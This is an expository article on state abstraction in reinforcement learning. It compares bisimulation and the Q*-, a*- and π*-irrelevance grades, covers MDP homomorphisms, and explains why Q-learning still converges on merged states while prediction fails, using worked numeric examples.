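# Q*-irrelevance and bisimulation: which details of the environment a state abstraction discards

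## States, action values and what it means to merge states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A state abstraction is a rule by which the agent treats different situations as the same. Suppose a robot delivers parcels along office corridors and receives a reward for each delivery. The colour of a corridor's walls affects neither the robot's movement nor its reward. If the robot kept separate records for the same corridor painted red and painted grey, it would have to learn everything twice. An abstraction that ignores colour avoids this repetition without reducing the reward the robot can earn.

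According to *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), approaches to abstraction differ mainly in which information they treat as important. Bisimulation, one of the strictest, merges two states only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probabilities of reaching each group of merged states. Q*-irrelevance is less strict and merges two states whenever each action, followed by the best possible behaviour, is worth the same total reward in both. It can therefore merge two junctions even if one leads to the post room and the other to the basement.

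Both definitions mention reward, and many agents train on reward alone. According to one argument, such an agent must end up representing the world in terms of its reward and discarding everything irrelevant to the goal, at least if it learns no model of its environment. Whether this is right depends on exactly what the agent learns and what it means for states to be merged inside it.

### Markov decision processes and action values

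The usual formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The reward function represents the goal. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so later rewards count for less.

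A policy π specifies what the agent does in each state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define the action value Q^π(s,a) as the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$$

If the agent behaves optimally after the first action, the value is Q*(s,a), and the next action is simply the best one available:

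$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^{*}(s',b)$$

An MDP may have several optimal policies but only one Q*. An agent that knows Q* needs nothing else to act well, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

Suppose the robot has just two states, the depot and the customer's door, and two actions, driving and unloading. Driving moves it from one place to the other and gives no reward. Unloading at the door gives a reward of 3 and returns the robot to the depot; unloading at the depot gives no reward and leaves it there. Let γ be 0.5, which is much lower than usual but gives round numbers. The best plan is to drive to the door, unload, and repeat. Let V be the value of the best action in a state. Then V(door) = 3 + 0.5 × V(depot), and V(depot) = 0.5 × V(door). Substituting gives V(door) = 3 + 0.25 × V(door), so V(door) is 4 and V(depot) is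 2. Unloading at the depot and driving away from the door are both mistakes. Each gives no reward and leaves the robot at the depot one step later, so each is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| Q* | drive | unload |
|---|---|---|
| depot | 2 | 1 |
| door | 1 | 4 |

Action values for a poor policy are different. If the robot always drives after its first action, unloading at the door is worth 3 because the robot gets the reward only once. The other three entries are 0.

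### Learning the values without a model

That calculation took the transitions and rewards as known. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, gets to the same numbers from experience. The agent takes action a in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s′, and adjusts one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

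The learning rate, α, sets how far a new experience moves the old estimate. Start with every entry at zero and α at 0.5. The robot unloads at the door, receives 3 and arrives at the depot, where the highest entry is still 0. The entry for unloading at the door becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.5. Next the robot drives from the depot to the door and receives nothing. Because the door now has an entry of 1.5, the entry for driving becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.375. The reward for the delivery now contributes to the value of the state before it. After enough trips, the entries for unloading and driving approach 4 and 2, respectively.

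Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates meet a further condition. For each state and action, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so they shrink, but not too fast. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. An agent that merges states doesn't meet the requirement for separate entries, because several states share one.

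The table does not record that driving from the depot leads to the door. The robot used that fact once, when it happened, and kept only a number. The agent is therefore model-free, meaning that it learns values or a policy from experience without learning an explicit model of the transitions. A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards and works out a policy from them. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, puts agents that learn only a policy in a separate family, though wider usage counts them as model-free too, and he describes the boundaries as loose. Watkins and Dayan also saw a continuum between model-free and model-based methods. If an agent stores its past episodes and replays them without end, Q-learning arrives at the optimal actions for the sample of the environment that the agent has met. A model-based method would calculate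 the same actions from the same data.

Q-learning on a full table, with one row per state, does not merge states. If two states have the same action values, their rows will converge to the same numbers, but the rows stay separate and the agent can still tell which state it is in. Merging has to come from either a designer who chooses an abstraction or the way a neural network compresses its input.

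### An abstraction is a function and also a partition

A state abstraction φ is a function from the states of the MDP to a set of abstract states, usually a smaller one. The agent receives φ(s) instead of s and uses it to learn and act. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman write Q-learning for this setting by replacing s and s′ in the original update with φ(s) and φ(s′).

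Suppose someone repaints the walls red or grey at random between the robot's steps. The MDP now has four states: depot with red walls, depot with grey walls, door with red walls, and door with grey walls. The Q* table has four rows, but the two depot rows are identical, and so are the two door rows. The function that drops the colour maps the four states to two. Equivalently, it divides the four states into two non-overlapping groups, which is called a partition.

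Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count two abstractions as the same if they group the states in the same way, whatever labels they give the groups. We can therefore treat an abstraction as a function, a partition or the relation "belongs to the same group as". *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the strictest grade, where model-irrelevance abstractions are exactly the functions that send each state to its group under a bisimulation, so the two terms describe the same thing even though they come from different literatures.

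Abstractions can also be compared by their partitions. An abstraction φ1 is finer than φ2, and φ2 coarser than φ1, if φ2 merges every pair of states that φ1 merges. Keeping all four of the robot's states apart is finer than dropping the colour, which is finer than merging everything into one state. Some abstractions can't be ordered this way. An abstraction that keeps only the colour is neither finer nor coarser than one that keeps only the location, though both have two abstract states, so the number of abstract states is not enough to tell which details an abstraction discards.

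Merging states can greatly reduce their number. Abel gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. A grid N cells wide and M cells long has N × M states, but the optimal values depend only on the distance to the exit, so M abstract states suffice. Merging can also rule out every good policy. If the delivery robot lumps everything into one state and follows a fixed rule, it must either always drive, which earns no reward, or always unload, which earns a reward at most once. As Abel points out, an agent cannot learn a good policy that its abstract states cannot represent.

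Merging can also damage prediction in a subtler way, as an example from Vereecken and colleagues shows. From a first state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. In 2a, action a then leads to state 3 with reward 0; in 2b, the same action leads to state 4 with reward 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the effect of action a in the merged state depends on which action the agent took one step earlier, so the abstract process no longer has the Markov property. One can still define an MDP on the merged states by taking a weighted average of the original states in each group, but different weights give different transition probabilities and rewards. This problem does not arise in the wall-colour example, because the red depot and the grey depot behave alike and every choice of weights gives the same result.

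### Encoders and near-merging

A robot that steers by camera cannot use a table with one row per state, because it will hardly ever receive the same image twice. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder, the first part of a neural network, turns the observation into a vector, and a second part computes action values or an action from that vector. If one image does not reveal the whole state, the encoder takes several recent ones. For a self-driving car, a good encoder would preserve the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians, and discard the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road.

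An encoder partitions observations in the sense just defined, since two observations fall into the same group if the encoder gives them identical vectors. The second part of the network must then assign them the same values, because it receives the same input for both. But it can also compute equal values from two quite different vectors, so equal outputs are weak evidence that the encoder has merged two observations.

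Identical vectors are rare in practice, however, because a vector's entries generally vary continuously with the pixels. An encoder might map the red corridor to (0.71, 0.20) and the grey one to (0.70, 0.21). By the strict definition it has merged nothing, but that description is clearly wrong if the vectors for the depot and the door are a hundred times further apart.

Exact definitions have the same problem even without a neural network. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) points out that bisimulation requires transition probabilities to agree exactly, but the probabilities in a real model are usually estimates. A tiny change in one estimate can stop two states from being bisimilar. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) adds that exact abstraction offers no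 benefit in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike.

Merging states whose values differ by no more than some tolerance does not give a partition. With a tolerance of 1, a state worth 2 merges with one worth 2.8, and that one merges with one worth 3.6, but the first and last differ by 1.6. Sorting the values into bins of fixed width does give a partition, but it separates near-equal values that lie on either side of a boundary. A distance between states avoids both problems because it records how far apart two states are without setting a cutoff. It also suits a network. Echchahed and Castro want nearby vectors to have similar values, so that what the agent learns about one state carries over to its neighbours.

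### Where the ideas came from

In 1960 Kemeny and Snell described when the states of a Markov chain, a random process without actions or rewards, can be lumped together so that the lumps also form a Markov chain. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces bisimulation back to this property. The word comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where Milner and Park worked out around 1980 when two processes can each match every step the other takes. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended the idea to probabilistic processes. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, then turned it into an algorithm for shrinking MDPs. The algorithm groups states with equal rewards, then repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their probability of landing in some other group,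 until no group needs splitting. The result is the coarsest partition that preserves both rewards and transitions. For the robot with the repainted walls, the algorithm stops right after the initial grouping, with one group for the depot and one for the door. Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence in 2003 and, as Ferns and colleagues report, found bisimulation the most appropriate. By then other researchers had proposed coarser abstractions that kept only values or only good actions. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged all of these into five levels, from bisimulation down to abstractions that keep only the best action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from their scheme to study agents built on large language models, and judges an abstraction by how well a fixed agent performs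 with it.

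## Five grades of state abstraction, from bisimulation to the best action

In each of Li and colleagues' five grades, an abstraction may merge two states only if they agree on a particular property. The strictest grade requires them to agree on every reward and every transition, while the loosest requires only that they share an optimal action. No grade requires any states to be merged, so an abstraction that merges nothing meets all five conditions. The coarsest partition a grade allows therefore shows how much that grade can discard.

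### The definitions

Under model-irrelevance, or bisimulation, merged states agree on what happens one step ahead. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then for every action a and every abstract state x,

$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in x} P(s'|s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in x} P(s'|s_2,a)$$

where s′ ∈ x means that φ sends s′ to x. The sums are there because the two states need not lead to the same next states, only to the same groups with the same probabilities.

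Under Qπ-irrelevance, merged states agree on the value of every action under every policy π that acts alike in merged states:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^{\pi}(s_1,a) = Q^{\pi}(s_2,a) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and all such } \pi$$

Q*-irrelevance demands this for optimal behaviour only:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^{*}(s_1,a) = Q^{*}(s_2,a) \quad \text{for all } a$$

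Q*-irrelevance still requires merged states to have the same optimal value for every action, including the bad ones. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) applies this condition to a robot that narrows its attention to part of a scene, and shows that doing so merges only states with equal optimal action values.

Under a*-irrelevance, each abstract state x has one action a_x that is optimal in all its members, and that action is worth the same in all of them:

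$$Q^{*}(s_1,a_x) = \max_b Q^{*}(s_1,b) = \max_b Q^{*}(s_2,b) = Q^{*}(s_2,a_x) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2 \in x$$

π*-irrelevance keeps the shared optimal action and drops the equality in the middle, so the members of a group may differ in value.

Walsh and colleagues list Chapman and Kaelbling's G-algorithm (1991) under Q*-irrelevance and McCallum's "utile distinction" (1995) under a*-irrelevance. They note that several of the older methods do not reach the coarsest partition their grade allows. For π*-irrelevance they cite *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (2005), in which Jong and Stone call a variable policy irrelevant if some optimal policy does not depend on it.

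Abel writes the a* condition as an equation between the best actions in two states, which is clear when each state has only one best action but less clear when actions tie. Suppose L is the only optimal action in one state, L and R are both optimal in a second, and R is the only optimal action in a third. The second state shares an optimal action with each of the others, but no action is optimal in all three. This is why the definition requires a single action that is optimal in every state of the group. It also means that the a* and π* grades may have no single coarsest partition, since the second state can be grouped with either of the others but not both.

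### Why each grade implies the next

Every model-irrelevant abstraction is also Qπ-irrelevant, every Qπ-irrelevant one is Q*-irrelevant, and so on down to π*-irrelevance. Each step has a short proof.

*From model-irrelevance to Qπ-irrelevance.* Suppose a policy π acts alike in merged states. We can calculate Q^π by setting all values to zero and applying its equation repeatedly. Merged states start with equal values. If their values are equal after k rounds, the sum over next states in round k + 1 depends only on the probability of reaching each group. Merged states have the same reward and the same probabilities of reaching each group, so their values are also equal after k + 1 rounds, and therefore in the limit.

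*From Qπ-irrelevance to Q*-irrelevance.* Policy improvement can start from any policy π that acts alike in merged states. In each state, it switches to the action with the highest Q^π. Merged states have the same Q^π, so the improved policy can also act alike in them. Repeating the improvement leads to an optimal policy, whose action values are Q*, so merged states also have the same Q*.

*From Q*-irrelevance to a*-irrelevance.* If two states have identical rows in the Q* table, the largest entry in each row has the same value and is in the same column.

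*From a*-irrelevance to π*-irrelevance.* The π* condition is the a* condition with one requirement removed.

The restriction to policies that act alike in merged states is necessary. The original theorem covered all policies, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gave a counterexample. In a similar example, the delivery robot may work in either of two buildings that differ only in colour. Its policy is to deliver parcels properly in the red building and to drive back and forth without unloading in the grey one. The two depots are bisimilar, but driving from the depot is worth 2 in the red building and 0 in the grey one, because the policy depends on the colour.

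*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, under any policy defined on the abstract states, bisimilar states have the same probability distribution of discounted return. This is stronger than showing that they have the same Q^π, which is only the mean of that distribution.

### Eight states, five partitions

A small example separates all five grades. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent has two actions, L and R. In the terminal state T, both actions give reward 0 and leave the agent in T. Actions in every other state lead to T unless the table lists a different next state.

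| State | Reward for L | Reward for R | Q*(s,L) | Q*(s,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p′ (p with another wall colour) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 0, leads to w | 0 | 1 |
| w | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| q | 0 | 0, leads to u | 0 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| v | −3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going right from r gives no immediate reward, but the agent then collects 2 at w, which is discounted to 0.5 × 2 = 1. Going right from q is also worth 1 if the agent goes right again at u. The coarsest partitions are as follows.

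| Grade | Coarsest partition | Classes | Fact lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-irrelevance | {p, p′} {r} {q} {w} {u} {v} {T} | 7 | the wall colour |
| Qπ-irrelevance | {p, p′, r} {q} {w} {u} {v} {T} | 6 | whether pay comes now or later |
| Q*-irrelevance | {p, p′, r, q} {w} {u} {v} {T} | 5 | whether the later pay depends on a further choice |
| a*-irrelevance | {p, p′, r, q, v} {w, u} {T} | 3 | how bad the wrong action is |
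| π*-irrelevance | {p, p′, r, q, v, w, u, T} | 1 | how much is at stake |

Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm finds the seven bisimulation classes. It first groups the states by reward, which gives {p, p′}, {r, q, T}, {w}, {u} and {v}. It then splits {r, q, T} into three, because R leads from r to w, from q to u, and from T back to T. After that, no group contains states that differ in their rewards or in which groups their actions lead to, so the algorithm stops with only p and p′ merged.

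Under Qπ-irrelevance, r joins them. Going right from r leads to w, where both actions give a reward of 2, so going right is worth 1 under every policy. The abstraction therefore no longer distinguishes a reward of 1 now from a reward of 2 one step later. It can also discard whether a reward is certain. Suppose we add a state where L gives a reward of 0 and R leads, with probability one half, to a place that gives a reward of 4 whatever the agent does, and otherwise to T. Going right is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, so Qπ-irrelevance also groups the new state with p, whose reward is certain, while bisimulation keeps the two separate.

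State q stays out of the group because its reward depends on what the agent does at u. Under a policy that goes left at u, going right from q is worth 0 rather than 1. Q*-irrelevance assumes the agent makes the best later choice, so it no longer distinguishes q from r. In the merged group, R leads to T, w or u depending on the state, so the agent can no longer predict its next state from the group's label.

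At the a* grade, v joins the group because R is the best action there and is worth 1, as it is in p. Going left loses 3 in v and nothing in p, but a*-irrelevance ignores the values of inferior actions. States w and u merge for the same reason, since both have a best value of 2, although either action earns it at w and only R earns it at u.

π*-irrelevance puts all eight states in one class, since R is an optimal action in each. It therefore merges states whose optimal values are 2, 1 and 0. Going right everywhere is still optimal, but Walsh and colleagues warn that an agent that plans or learns on π*-merged states can end up with a suboptimal policy, which is not true of the other four grades.

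The merger of p with r depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.9, going right from r or q would be worth 1.8, and neither state could join p under Q*-irrelevance. The bisimulation classes would not change, because the definition of bisimulation doesn't contain γ. Such equalities between Q* values would be rare in an environment with many different rewards, but they are common in mazes. If the only reward is 1 for stepping through the exit, and moves are deterministic, every positive optimal value is a power of γ. Two squares then have the same row in the Q* table whenever each of the four moves leaves the agent as far from the exit when made from one square as from the other, whatever side passages lie along the way.

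Dropping values can reduce an abstraction from infinitely many states to finitely many. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) considers an agent that searches an infinite grid for a goal. The agent never observes its position, only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal or took it farther away. An abstraction that sorts the agent's past moves and signals into eight directions of travel is enough to find the goal in nearly the shortest time from any distance. An abstraction that preserved values would need a separate state for every distance, and so infinitely many states, because the goal is worth less the farther away it is.

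### Differences that never change the best action

Q*-irrelevance keeps more than an agent needs to act well, though it is often described as keeping just that. For example, it separates p and v because going left has a different optimal value in each, even though an optimal agent never goes left and gets 1 by going right in both states.

Walsh and colleagues built a grid world in which this happens on a larger scale. Besides its two coordinates, X and Y, the agent's state includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Anywhere in the grid the agent can advance the counter by one, at a cost of 1, or advance the colour by one, at a cost of 1 plus the number of the current colour. Neither action moves it, so both are a waste. They then found which variables each grade treats as relevant:

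| Grade | Relevant variables | Abstract states per location, if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| no abstraction | X, Y, colour, counter | 100 |
| Q*-irrelevance | X, Y, colour | 10 |
| a*-irrelevance | X, Y | 1 |
| π*-irrelevance | X | fewer than 1 |

Q*-irrelevance keeps the colour only because it determines the penalty for an action that no sensible agent takes. The agent controls the counter completely, but the counter affects no reward and nothing else in the grid, so even bisimulation can ignore it. Bisimulation preserves differences in rewards and in the transitions that affect them, but not everything that an agent can influence.

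The extra detail can be useful if the agent sometimes takes the wrong action. Suppose it does so one time in ten. Then p is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and v is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. An agent that explores by trying random actions will make such mistakes, so it would do better to explore in p.

Jong and Stone's experiments concern the step from a* to π*. They used the Taxi task, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid must pick up a passenger at one of four stops and deliver them to one of the four. Each step has a reward of −1 and a delivery has a reward of 20. The task has 500 states, counting the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. Until the passenger is picked up, the destination doesn't affect the best action, because the taxi has to reach the passenger first. An abstraction that ignores the destination until pickup reduces the 500 states to 200 and is π*-irrelevant.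 It is not a*-irrelevant, because the best action has a lower value when the destination is farther from the passenger's stop.

To discover such variables, Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and tested statistically whether some action was best for every destination. They needed repeated runs because when two actions are equally good, a single run will nearly always estimate one of them slightly higher, and which one may vary with the destination by chance. When the passenger was waiting at the upper-left stop, they found the destination irrelevant at every position of the taxi. When the passenger was aboard, they found it relevant everywhere except on four squares at the bottom middle, where the walls make driving north optimal for any destination.

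They also point out a problem with removing variables one at a time. If a state description contains the same important variable twice, an agent can do without either copy but needs at least one of them.

### Mirror images and MDP homomorphisms

All five grades compare an action in one state with the same action in another. This makes them blind to symmetry, as a grid of four cells is enough to show. Put the goal G at the top right, A at the top left, B at the bottom right and C at the bottom left. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching G pays 1, every other move pays 0, and an agent in G stays there. With γ at 0.5, the optimal action values are:

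| | north | east | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (top left) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B (bottom right) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C (bottom left) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| G (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are mirror images across the diagonal from C to G. Anyone solving the puzzle by hand would treat them as one case: the goal is next door, so step into it. But moving east pays 1 in A and 0 in B, so they are not bisimilar. Their rows in the table differ, so Q*-irrelevance does not merge them either. Even π*-irrelevance keeps them apart, because the only optimal action is east in A and north in B. (C is a tied state of the kind described earlier. North and east are equally good there, so π*-irrelevance can group C with A or with B, but not with both.)

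The remedy is to relabel the actions as well as merge the states. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define an MDP homomorphism as a function f that maps states to the states of a reduced MDP, together with a separate function g_s for each state s that maps the actions available in s to actions of the reduced MDP. Writing P′ and r′ for the transitions and rewards of the reduced MDP, the conditions are

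$$r'(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s,a)$$

$$P'(x \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' : f(s') = x} P(s'|s,a)$$

for every state s, action a and reduced state x. If every g_s leaves the actions as they are, these are the conditions for model-irrelevance, and f is an ordinary bisimulation. The extra freedom comes from letting g_s differ from state to state.

In the grid, f can map A and B to a single state M. The actions in A keep their labels, while in B north swaps with east and south swaps with west. Moving north from B then counts as "east" and reaches the goal for a reward of 1, just as east does from A. Moving west from B counts as "south" and leads to C, as south does from A. The other two actions run into walls in both cells. All the conditions hold, and the grid shrinks from four states to three. This symmetry exists only because G lies on the diagonal. If the goal were in the top-left corner, the mirror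 line would be different.

The relabelling can also merge actions within a state. From C, north and east both lead to M for no reward, so they can become one action, "approach". South and west both run into a wall, so they can become a second action. M needs three actions, to step into the goal, stay put and go back to C, and G needs one. The original grid has 16 pairs of a state and an action, and the reduced one has six. Ravindran and Barto minimise the number of these pairs rather than the number of states.

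Pairs with the same image have the same optimal value, as Ravindran and Barto proved in earlier work. The table bears this out: the rows for A and B contain the same four numbers, and the swap puts them in the same order. An agent can therefore find the best policy in the reduced MDP and "lift" it to the original. If the reduced policy π′ takes action a′ in state f(s), the lifted policy divides that probability equally among the original actions that g_s maps to a′:

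$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{\pi'(f(s),\, g_s(a))}{\text{number of actions in } s \text{ with the same image as } a}$$

So "approach" in C means moving north half the time and east half the time, and stepping into the goal from M means moving east in A and north in B.

The lifted policy depends on s and not just on f(s). An agent that received only the label M would know that the goal was one step away but not in which direction. So the agent can't forget which side of the diagonal it is on under a homomorphism, the way it can forget the colour of the walls under a bisimulation. It can ignore the side while it works out the values of its actions, but it needs to know the side to choose a move.

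Exact symmetry is as fragile as exact bisimulation. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a grid where moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north with probability 0.8, and a failed move leaves the agent in place. Their approximate homomorphism merges the pairs anyway and gives the reduced MDP a weighted average of their rewards and transitions. The price is a possible loss of value, for which they derive an upper limit:

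$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

K_r is the largest error in any reward, K_p is the largest total error in the probabilities of reaching the groups from any one pair, and δ is the range of rewards in the reduced MDP. In the four-cell example with equal weights, the average chance of success is 0.85. The expected reward for stepping into the goal is then off by 0.05 in both A and B, K_p is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and δ is 0.85. The limit is 4 × (0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 0.37, a large share of the best possible value of about 0.95. The actual loss is zero because the lifted policy still steps straight into the goal from A and B. From C, the agent needs one successful move north and one successful move east, and the order in which it attempts them doesn't affect the expected discounted reward.

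## Why Q-learning survives Q*-irrelevance and prediction does not

An agent can use merged states to plan, by calculating a policy from a model of them, or to run Q-learning, with one table row for each group. Walsh and colleagues restate the theorems of Li and colleagues on when each method gives a policy that is optimal in the original environment. The middle columns of the table below summarise these theorems; the "greedy" policy takes the action with the highest learned value. The last column follows from the eight-state example and covers the expected next reward and the probability of reaching each group.

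| Grade | Planning | Q-learning | Predictable next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-irrelevance | optimal | converges to Q* | yes |
| Qπ-irrelevance | optimal | converges to Q* | not in general |
| Q*-irrelevance | optimal | converges to Q* | not in general |
| a*-irrelevance | optimal | greedy policy is optimal, but some values may never settle | not in general |
| π*-irrelevance | can be suboptimal | can settle on a suboptimal policy | not in general |

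### Why the weights make no difference

To plan with merged states, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for each group x. It can take a weighted average over the members, with weights w_s that add up to 1:

$$\bar r(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s\, r(s,a), \qquad \bar P(y|x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s \sum_{s' \in y} P(s'|s,a)$$

Suppose the abstraction is Q*-irrelevant. Let q(x,a) be the optimal action value that all members of x share, and let v(x) be the largest of these over the actions. Every next state in group y then has the optimal value v(y), so for every member s of x,

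$$q(x,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{y} v(y) \sum_{s' \in y} P(s'|s,a)$$

The reward and the transition probabilities on the right may differ from one member to another, but the total can't, because the left side is the same for all of them. Multiplying by w_s and adding up over the members gives

$$q(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{y} \bar P(y|x,a)\, v(y)$$

This is the optimality equation of the merged MDP, and it has only one solution when γ is below 1. The merged MDP therefore has the same optimal action values as the original. The choice of weights doesn't affect this result because the values being averaged are equal.

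In the group {p, p′, r, q} from the eight-state example, going right is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 from p or p′ and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 from r or q. If all four states have equal weight, the average reward is 0.5 and the chance of reaching a state worth 2 is one half, so going right is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. Putting nine tenths of the weight on p and the rest on r also gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.

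In Q-learning, the weights depend on how often the agent happens to be in each member of a group. Each update moves an entry towards the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next group. If the largest error in the table is e, the expected target is wrong by at most γe for every member of the group. The errors therefore shrink just as they do with separate rows, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every group and its learning rates meet Watkins and Dayan's condition.

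The weights do affect the values that the shared entry takes before it converges. While the entries for w and u are still zero, the target for going right is 1 from p but 0 from r, and the shared entry lies in between. It reaches 1 only after the agent has learned the values of w and u.

### What goes wrong below Q*

At the a* grade, this argument works only for the best action. The group is {p, p′, r, q, v}. Going right is worth 1 in all five states, so its entry converges to 1. Going left is worth −3 in v and 0 in the others, so its entry depends on which states the agent has been visiting. If the agent alternates between ever longer spells mostly in v and mostly elsewhere, the entry can rise and fall forever. Under a fixed behaviour policy, the proportion of visits to each state settles, and so does the entry. In either case the entry for going left ends up no higher than 0, so the greedy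 policy correctly goes right.

π*-irrelevance also gives up the equality for the best action, and a two-state example is enough to break it. In state a, going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right gives nothing and leads to b. In state b, going left gives nothing, going right gives 4, and both end the episode. With γ at 0.5, right is worth 2 in a and 4 in b, and it is the best action in both, so π*-irrelevance may merge them.

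If a has weight 0.9 and b has weight 0.1, going left from the merged state gives 0.9 on average and ends the episode. Going right gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on average and returns the agent to the merged state with probability 0.9. Going right and then left is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.81, and going right every time is worth about 0.73. Both are less than 0.9, so the planner goes left everywhere and gets 1 from a instead of the 2 it would get by going right. The merged model contains a loop that doesn't exist in the environment. In the environment, going right from a always leads to the reward of 4.

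A weight of about 0.9 can arise from the agent's own behavior. Suppose every episode starts in a, and the agent takes its preferred action nine times in ten and the other action otherwise. If it prefers left, it visits b once for every ten visits to a, so the weight on a is about 0.91 and left still looks better. If it prefers right, the weight on a is only about 0.53, and right looks far better. Q-learning can therefore settle on either policy, depending on its early estimates. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work with such an abstraction. Policy search compares whole policies by the reward they earn, and here "always right" earns 2 from the start while "always left" earns 1.

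Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives a counterexample in which the actions produce the misleading weights. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while action β gives 0 and 1/2. With γ = 0, α is better in both states. But α always leads to state 0, whereas β leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that merges the two states therefore gets an average reward of 1/6 if it always takes α and 1/4 if it always takes β. It concludes that β is better, since it cannot tell that α's average is lower only because α always leads to state 0.

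### What the agent can no longer predict

Q*-irrelevance preserves the total reward for acting optimally but discards how that total comes about. Suppose an agent is in the group {p, p′, r, q} and tries to predict the result of going right and then left. From p it would receive 1 and then 0, from r it would receive 0 and then 2, and from q it would receive nothing. The discounted totals are 1, 1 and 0. The group's label is the same in each case, so the agent can neither predict the rewards nor evaluate this plan, though it knows exactly what going right is worth if it then acts optimally. Bisimulation merges only p and p′, for which every sequence of actions has the same consequences.

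Estimating a model of the merged states doesn't recover the lost detail. If the four states are weighted equally, the model's average reward for going right is 0.5, which is not the reward in any of them. The estimates also depend on how often the agent visits each state. If the agent starts passing through p more often, the estimated reward rises towards 1 and the estimated chance of reaching w or u falls, even though the environment hasn't changed. The action value calculated from these wrong estimates is still correct, so a planner can rely on the model even though it would be useless for forecasting.

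The merged process need not be Markov, as in Vereecken and colleagues' example. Hutter constructs a case in which two merged states have the same value but different futures. With γ at 0.5, the first state gives no reward and always leads to states worth 4/3. The second gives a reward of 1/6 and leads half the time to states worth 4/3 and otherwise to states worth 2/3. Both are worth 2/3.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a simulation of Q-learning on one of Hutter's non-Markov examples, with γ = 0.9. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates converged to the optimal action values. Convergence alone does not guarantee that the limits are optimal. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) describes an earlier proof that Q-learning converges when an agent treats its latest measurement as the state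 of a partly hidden environment, but that proof did not establish what the limits meant. Under Q*-irrelevance, the limits are the optimal action values.

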